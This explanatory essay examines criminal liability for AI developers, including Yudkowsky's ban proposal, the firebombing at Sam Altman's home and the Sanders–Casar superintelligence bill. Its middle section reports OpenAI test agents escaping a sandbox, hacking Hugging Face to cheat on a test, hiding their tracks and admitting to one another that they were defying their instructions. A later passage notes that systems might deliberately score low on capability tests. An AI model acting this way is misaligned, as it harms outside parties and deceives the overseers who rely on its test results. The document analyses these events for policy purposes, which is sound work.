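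Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that superintelligence would kill everyone, has proposed a treaty backed by military force. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), he called on governments to make immediate international agreements, track every specialised AI chip sold, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he explains that he meant governments enforcing a ban after diplomacy had failed, and that conventional missiles would be enough.

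Yudkowsky rejects the claim that such a ban would need a worldwide tyranny. In the 1940s and 1950s, some people thought that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting nuclear weapons, and they were wrong. The precedent is encouraging, but nine countries have nuclear weapons, and North Korea built its bomb after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The world has survived this spread, but if he is right about the danger, it might not survive even one uncontrolled superintelligence, so a treaty on AI would have to work better than the nuclear one.

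### The attack on Sam Altman

Talk of traitors and executions might also encourage private violence. Someone who believes that AI executives deserve to die, and that no court will try them, may decide to act alone.

At about 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It set fire to an outside gate and injured nobody, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away.

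The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) sets out allegations that a Texas man struck the glass doors of an AI company's building with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police reportedly found kerosene and a document called "Your Last Warning", which advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors and listed names and addresses. OPB reported that the federal complaint also quotes him as writing about "our impending extinction".

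The main federal charge, attempting to destroy property with explosives, carries five to twenty years in prison. He also faces a state charge of attempted murder, to which he has pleaded not guilty.

The prosecution and defence disagree about the motive. The district attorney said Moreno-Gama had tried to kill Altman for his work on AI. The defence lawyer, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" and said Moreno-Gama had been in an acute mental health crisis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). In July, Ward said Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis, and a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

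The case therefore tells us little about the effect of calling developers traitors. The U.S. Department of Justice's summary of the document mentions neither treason nor trials, and if Moreno-Gama was psychotic, what he had read may explain very little. But the worry doesn't depend on one case, since violent threats against AI companies were rising by July, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026).

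### Lawful force and private violence

Yudkowsky published his essay three days after the attack. His main argument against private violence is that it would not work. If anything happened to Altman, he writes, "AI would go on", because the other companies would continue and OpenAI would find another leader. He adds that the attack harmed the cause of preventing extinction.

Yudkowsky thinks only law can solve the problem, by which he means "state-backed universal conditional applications of force meant to be predictable and avoided". The same rule would apply to everyone, and people could avoid the force by obeying it. If this worked perfectly, the state would never have to punish anyone. He wants Altman to face the same ban on building superintelligence as everyone else on Earth, and otherwise to have no more reason to fear violence than before.

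A firebombing has none of these features. The attacker picks one executive out of many, and the victim could not have made himself safe by following a rule. A ban passed in advance would meet Yudkowsky's standard. A tribunal applying a retroactive law would have the state behind it, but developers could not have known beforehand what to avoid.

Yudkowsky also says that some opponents taunt people for fearing extinction but not being violent. He tells young readers to ignore them, reasoning that these opponents would be afraid to provoke violence if they expected it to hurt AI companies. He also rejects calling criticism of AI "stochastic terrorism", meaning speech that will sooner or later move some unknown listener to violence. He says that the leaders of a movement should ask their followers to be peaceful, and that they do, but that a society can't choose what to discuss based on what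 might upset a madman.

This is a convincing defence of warning people about extinction, because they need to hear the warning if it is true. It is a weaker defence of saying that executives deserve to die. Campaigners can explain the danger and demand a ban without saying that, so the public would lose little by not hearing it.

One reader of the essay agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that only governments can provide it, citing the English Parliament's war against King Charles I. Another argued that people underestimate how often violent movements succeed because the winners later hide or excuse what they did. A defender of the essay answered that Yudkowsky's claim was limited to countries with functioning police. A reader who had reviewed research on protests was 80% confident that violent ones don't work and 90% confident that peaceful ones do,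 but gave only a 40% chance that violence backfires.

The historical examples don't support the idea that attacking executives would stop AI. A revolution has to defeat one government, whereas stopping superintelligence means restraining companies in several countries at once, for as long as the technology is dangerous.

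## What criminal liability do AI developers face now, and what do lawmakers propose?

Under current American law, prosecutors could probably charge developers whose recklessness led an AI system to kill people, but they could do little if the system had only put people in danger. Juliette Kayyem, a former homeland security official, argued in The Atlantic in September 2026 that the tools to punish people who threaten everyone's survival already exist. A break-in two months earlier suggests that prosecutors have fewer of these tools than she implied, at least when nobody has died.

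### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and put them in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep software away from outside computers. According to *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026), the agents escaped, reached the internet, and hacked Hugging Face and at least one other company to try to cheat on the test and cover their tracks. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

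The agents acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If a human hacker had written such messages, prosecutors could have used them as a confession. But Slabe describes the agents' conduct as criminal in substance but "unreachable in law". An AI can't commit a crime, and a company is normally guilty only if a human who works for it is.

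The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who intentionally get into a computer without permission. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another across the early internet. He meant it to spread quietly, but it multiplied much faster than he expected and crashed thousands of machines. Morris argued that he had not intended any damage, but the courts convicted him under the Act because he had intended the program to enter computers he had no right to use. He got three years' probation, community service and a fine of about $10,000. Prosecutors could use this reasoning against OpenAI's staff only if the staff had meant the agents to leave the sandbox.

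Reckless endangerment doesn't require intent to break in. Section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code makes it a misdemeanour, with up to a year in prison, to recklessly do something that may put another person in danger of death or serious injury. But Hugging Face hosts software and data, and nothing suggests that the attack put anyone's life at risk. A prosecutor would also have to find someone at OpenAI who foresaw a dangerous escape and ran the test anyway.

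That second requirement will be easier to meet next time. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" in its August 26 report. If the company ran a similar test now and the agents broke into a hospital's network, its managers could hardly say that the possibility had never occurred to them. Anthropic has had a warning too. When it reviewed its own tests, it found three intrusions it had not noticed, which it blamed on a "misunderstanding" that left the test environments unsealed. On that account, the staff were negligent at worst, but a second such misunderstanding would look much more like recklessness.

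The prosecutor would still need a suitable statute. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has no general offence of reckless endangerment, and neither does federal law. Legislators could fill this gap fairly easily. The Model Penal Code presumes both recklessness and danger when someone knowingly points a gun at another person, even if the person holding it believes it isn't loaded. A similar presumption could apply to anyone who runs a powerful hacking system with reduced safeguards and without checking that the sandbox is sealed.

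### What happens if someone dies

Manslaughter law would apply if an AI system killed people and the developer had been reckless, but the penalties are much lighter than the death sentences imposed at Nuremberg. In California, involuntary manslaughter carries at most four years in prison per count. In 2020 the Californian power company PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts after its badly maintained equipment started the fire that destroyed the town of Paradise. The judge fined the company about $3.5 million, the most the law allowed, and nobody went to prison. A prosecutor who wanted a life sentence for an AI executive would have to prove murder, as the state did against Marjorie Knoller after her dogs killed a neighbor.

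In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI shares liability for a 2025 shooting at Florida State University in which two people died. The suspect had consulted ChatGPT. Under Florida law, a person who aids or counsels a crime is as guilty as the one who commits it. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible.

Florida's case is difficult because an accomplice must intend the crime to happen. Usually nobody at an AI company knows what a particular customer is planning, and a chatbot's answers don't show what its makers wanted. The case would be stronger if employees had read the conversations and let them continue. Even a conviction would set only a limited precedent for campaigners, because it would involve a crime that a person committed and a chatbot made easier, while they mainly fear a system that does harm without any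 human wanting it.

In November 2026, California filed a civil suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, seeking civil penalties and court orders that would change how the company works. The state needs to show only that its claims are more likely true than not, whereas a criminal prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Nobody can go to prison as a result of the suit, but an order requiring OpenAI to seal its sandboxes could do more to prevent another escape than convicting one of its engineers.

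Hugging Face itself did not sue. It partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage, which Slabe considers rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. The new state AI laws arguably didn't even require OpenAI to report the attack, according to a Lawfare analysis that Slabe cites. The proposed FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require incident reports and independent audits. It would help the public learn what had happened, but Slabe objects that reporting rules cannot mark conduct as wrongful.

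### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar used the Hugging Face attack to argue for a much stronger measure. They announced their bill on September 3, 2026, and unveiled the full legislation on September 23. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, criticizes OpenAI for taking nearly two weeks to discover what its agents were doing. It also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each promised to stop or pause development if their technology outran their ability to keep it safe. The sponsors say the bill would hold the companies to those promises.

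The Sanders bill would permanently ban anyone from building or deploying superintelligence. According to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026), a system qualifies if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first definition is close to the usual meaning of superintelligence, but it doesn't require the system to outperform humans by a wide margin.

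It would also pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. By common estimates, OpenAI used about twice that for GPT-4, which it released in 2023, so this would cover every leading model. The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. The company would have to submit its plans before starting work and get approval before releasing the system, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

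The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Officials might be unable to delete a system capable of overthrowing the government, so the ban would have to stop developers before they built one.

Sanders and Casar write in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, that the penalties apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pause or the ban. The penalties include up to twenty years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty", or dissolution, for companies. But dissolving a company wouldn't erase its models or its engineers' knowledge, and a rival might buy the models unless the government took control of them.

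Sanders and Casar describe their bill's maximum sentence of twenty years as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. One federal law does set a twenty-year maximum for helping a foreign terrorist group, or a government that sponsors terrorism, with a nuclear weapons programme. But the bill's maximum is lower than the 25-year minimum for illegally making an atomic weapon, although its sponsors believe superintelligence could be even more dangerous.

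The summary doesn't mention what state of mind a prosecutor would have to prove. When a criminal law doesn't specify one, American courts usually assume that the defendant must have known the facts that made the conduct a crime, especially if the penalty is severe. In 1994 the Supreme Court heard the case of Harold Staples, who had not registered his rifle as a machine gun even though it could fire automatically. He said it had never fired automatically for him. The offence carried up to ten years in prison, and the court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew the rifle could fire automatically.

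A developer could say the same about a system that turned out far more capable than anyone had expected. An attempt would often be easier to prove, because the prosecutor would have to show what the developer was trying to build, and several companies have announced that they are trying to build superintelligence. However, companies would presumably stop making such announcements if the bill passed.

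Some of the bill's supporters work for these companies. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), the Associated Press report on the bill, includes statements from two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out wonderfully or terribly, and objected to "playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely result of the present course. Since employees can support a twenty-year sentence for continuing their employers' work, punishing future violations evidently alienates insiders less than calling them traitors does.

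Brendan Steinhauser, the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, who also worries about superintelligence, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach" was necessary. Casar said that some people, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement because they worry that China would carry on. The bill would direct the government to seek such agreements, but the American pause would begin without waiting for them. Sanders compared the task of seeking them to the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev.

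The bill has little chance of passing soon. Republicans controlled Congress when Sanders and Casar introduced it, and President Trump opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

### Would developers know what was forbidden?

The US Constitution requires criminal laws to be clear enough for ordinary people to understand what they forbid. Courts can strike down a law that is too vague, because it gives people no fair warning and lets prosecutors choose whom to punish. Clarity matters more when the penalty is twenty years in prison than when it is a fine.

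The sponsors' first summary covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It did not specify whether the humans were average people or the best in each field, or how many tasks made a broad range. Today's leading models already outdo most people at mathematics, programming and many professional exams, so a prosecutor could have argued that companies were already selling superintelligence. The version Stan describes is narrower, because a system must beat humans, not just match them, in most domains or tasks. But experts could still disagree about whether a model met the definition, depending on which tasks they counted.

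The other part of the bill's definition covers what a system is capable of. A law that applied only after an AI had caused human extinction would be useless, because it would be too late to hold a trial. But nobody can safely test whether an AI could overthrow the government by letting it try, so a jury would have to rely on experts' predictions.

In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law partly because it required this kind of guesswork. The law imposed longer sentences on people with earlier convictions for crimes that posed a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and estimate how dangerous it was, which the court found hopelessly vague. But the court also said that a jury can judge whether a defendant's actual conduct created a substantial risk, so ordinary reckless endangerment laws are safe. The bill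 falls somewhere in between, because jurors would be considering a machine that exists but would have to imagine the coup.

A better approach is to ban measurable precursors, as governments do with nuclear weapons. International inspectors treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and they can weigh it without judging what its owner intends. The equivalent for AI might be a test of whether a system can copy itself to another computer, acquire money or computing power without permission, or systematically deceive the people overseeing it. The law would have to define the test and what score is too high.

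The bill lists what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, they include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions, and Casar described the bill as banning systems that display them. These are the right things to worry about, but without a threshold they cover far too much, including a program that deceives humans by bluffing at poker.

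Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes this objection more sharply, arguing that by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The libertarian magazine has a point, because the sponsors cite agents that hid their cheating as a reason for the law, and those agents would apparently be illegal under it. Sanders and Casar could reply that they want to ban such systems, and that the Hugging Face attack shows why. That would answer the complaint that the ban reaches today's AI, but not the complaint about fair notice, because developers would still need to know how much deception the law allows.

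Precise limits have a weakness too, since companies design products to fit just inside them. When Congress banned assault weapons in 1994, it defined many of them by features such as bayonet mounts and flash suppressors. Manufacturers removed enough of these features to comply and kept selling very similar rifles. An AI company could likewise train a system to score just below the limit on each test while remaining dangerous in ways nobody had thought to measure. A capable system might even score low on the tests deliberately.

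The charter system offers a way out of this dilemma. If the crime were training a system above 10²⁵ operations without the department's permission, the law would be as clear as any other cap on computing power, and a company that wasn't sure could ask. The department could use broad and flexible standards to decide which projects to approve, since a refusal doesn't send anyone to prison. Officials would settle the vague question of what counts as superintelligence in advance, and the jury would only have to decide whether the company had a charter.

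### A crime of failing to prevent harm

Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge and a former lawyer in Australia, has proposed a new crime for companies that doesn't require a definition of superintelligence. The proposal is modelled on a 2023 British fraud law. Under that law, if someone associated with a large organisation commits fraud to benefit it, the organisation is also guilty unless it proves it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

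Under Slabe's version, the prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a certain threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it. Internal use would count as deployment. The company could escape conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. The prosecutor would not have to prove what the AI, or any particular employee, was thinking. A trial would therefore be mostly about the company's safeguards, which the company would have to explain in public.

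This would fit the Hugging Face attack much better than the existing crimes. OpenAI built and was running the agents. The prosecutor would have to show that the damage exceeded the threshold, which might be difficult because the company contained it. OpenAI would then have to persuade the court that it was reasonable to reduce the agents' safeguards inside a sandbox they could escape from, and to take nearly two weeks to notice.

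Slabe considers two alternatives. The first, from the law professor Mihailis Diamantis, would treat an AI's conduct as the company's own, much as American law already treats an employee's. Slabe objects that this would ignore how careful the company had been, and that courts would have to infer a guilty state of mind from patterns of harmful behaviour, which may be difficult to prove. The second is strict liability, which would make the company guilty however careful it was. Slabe is sympathetic to strict liability in civil cases, and Gabriel Weil has compared developing advanced AI to keeping wild animals in that context. But convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a criminal conviction is supposed to express.

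Slabe defends making the accused company prove its innocence on the grounds that the company has the evidence. American courts also allow this within limits. In 1977 the Supreme Court let New York require a man accused of murder to prove that he had acted under extreme emotional disturbance, since the prosecutor still had to prove the killing.

The word "reasonable" is the more serious problem. Companies know roughly how to prevent fraud, but Hubinger has said that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to align a superintelligence. A company could be acquitted because it followed the industry's best practice, even if that practice was far from adequate. A court could instead rule that if no known precaution is adequate, the only reasonable course is not to build the system. The offence would then amount to a ban, but developers would learn this only at their trial.

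Slabe expects few convictions and wants the offence mainly to change how companies behave. The offence seems well suited to harm on the scale of Hugging Face, where companies and courts can learn from each case, but it is a poor safeguard against extinction because it applies only after the harm.

### How the proposals compare with a Nuremberg-style trial

| Measure | Notice to developers | What the accuser must prove | Who could be punished | Penalty |
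|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuremberg-style trial under a new law | None, if governments pass the law afterwards | Each defendant's knowledge and part in the deaths | Any developer the court can get hold of | Probably up to life in prison |
| Manslaughter | Clear | Deaths, causation and a guilty state of mind | People and companies | Up to four years per count in California |
| Reckless endangerment | Clear in general, untested for AI | A danger of death or serious injury, recklessly created | Mainly people, in states with such a law | One year under the Model Penal Code; seven in New York |
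| California's civil suit | Depends on existing civil law | That the state's claims are probably true | OpenAI | Civil penalties and court orders |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Clear for the computing limit, poor for "superintelligence" | An attempt to break the ban or the pause | People and companies under American law | Up to twenty years; dissolution |
| Slabe's offence | In advance, though "reasonable" is uncertain | Serious harm by the company's AI | Companies | Conviction, supervised reforms, perhaps withdrawal of a model |

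A charge of exceeding the proposed ban's computing limit would be the easiest to prove, because data centre records would show how many operations a company had used. The ban's main weakness is that an American law can't stop a company in China. An international tribunal could in theory try developers from every country, but China would have to hand over the developers there, which is no easier to arrange than the treaty Sanders wants.

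People who prefer a Nuremberg-style trial have a good reason to support a ban now. If a forbidden system later killed millions, the survivors could try its developers for manslaughter and for breaking the ban, which was already law when they built the system. The developers could not argue that governments had allowed the work, and the court would not have to invent a crime.
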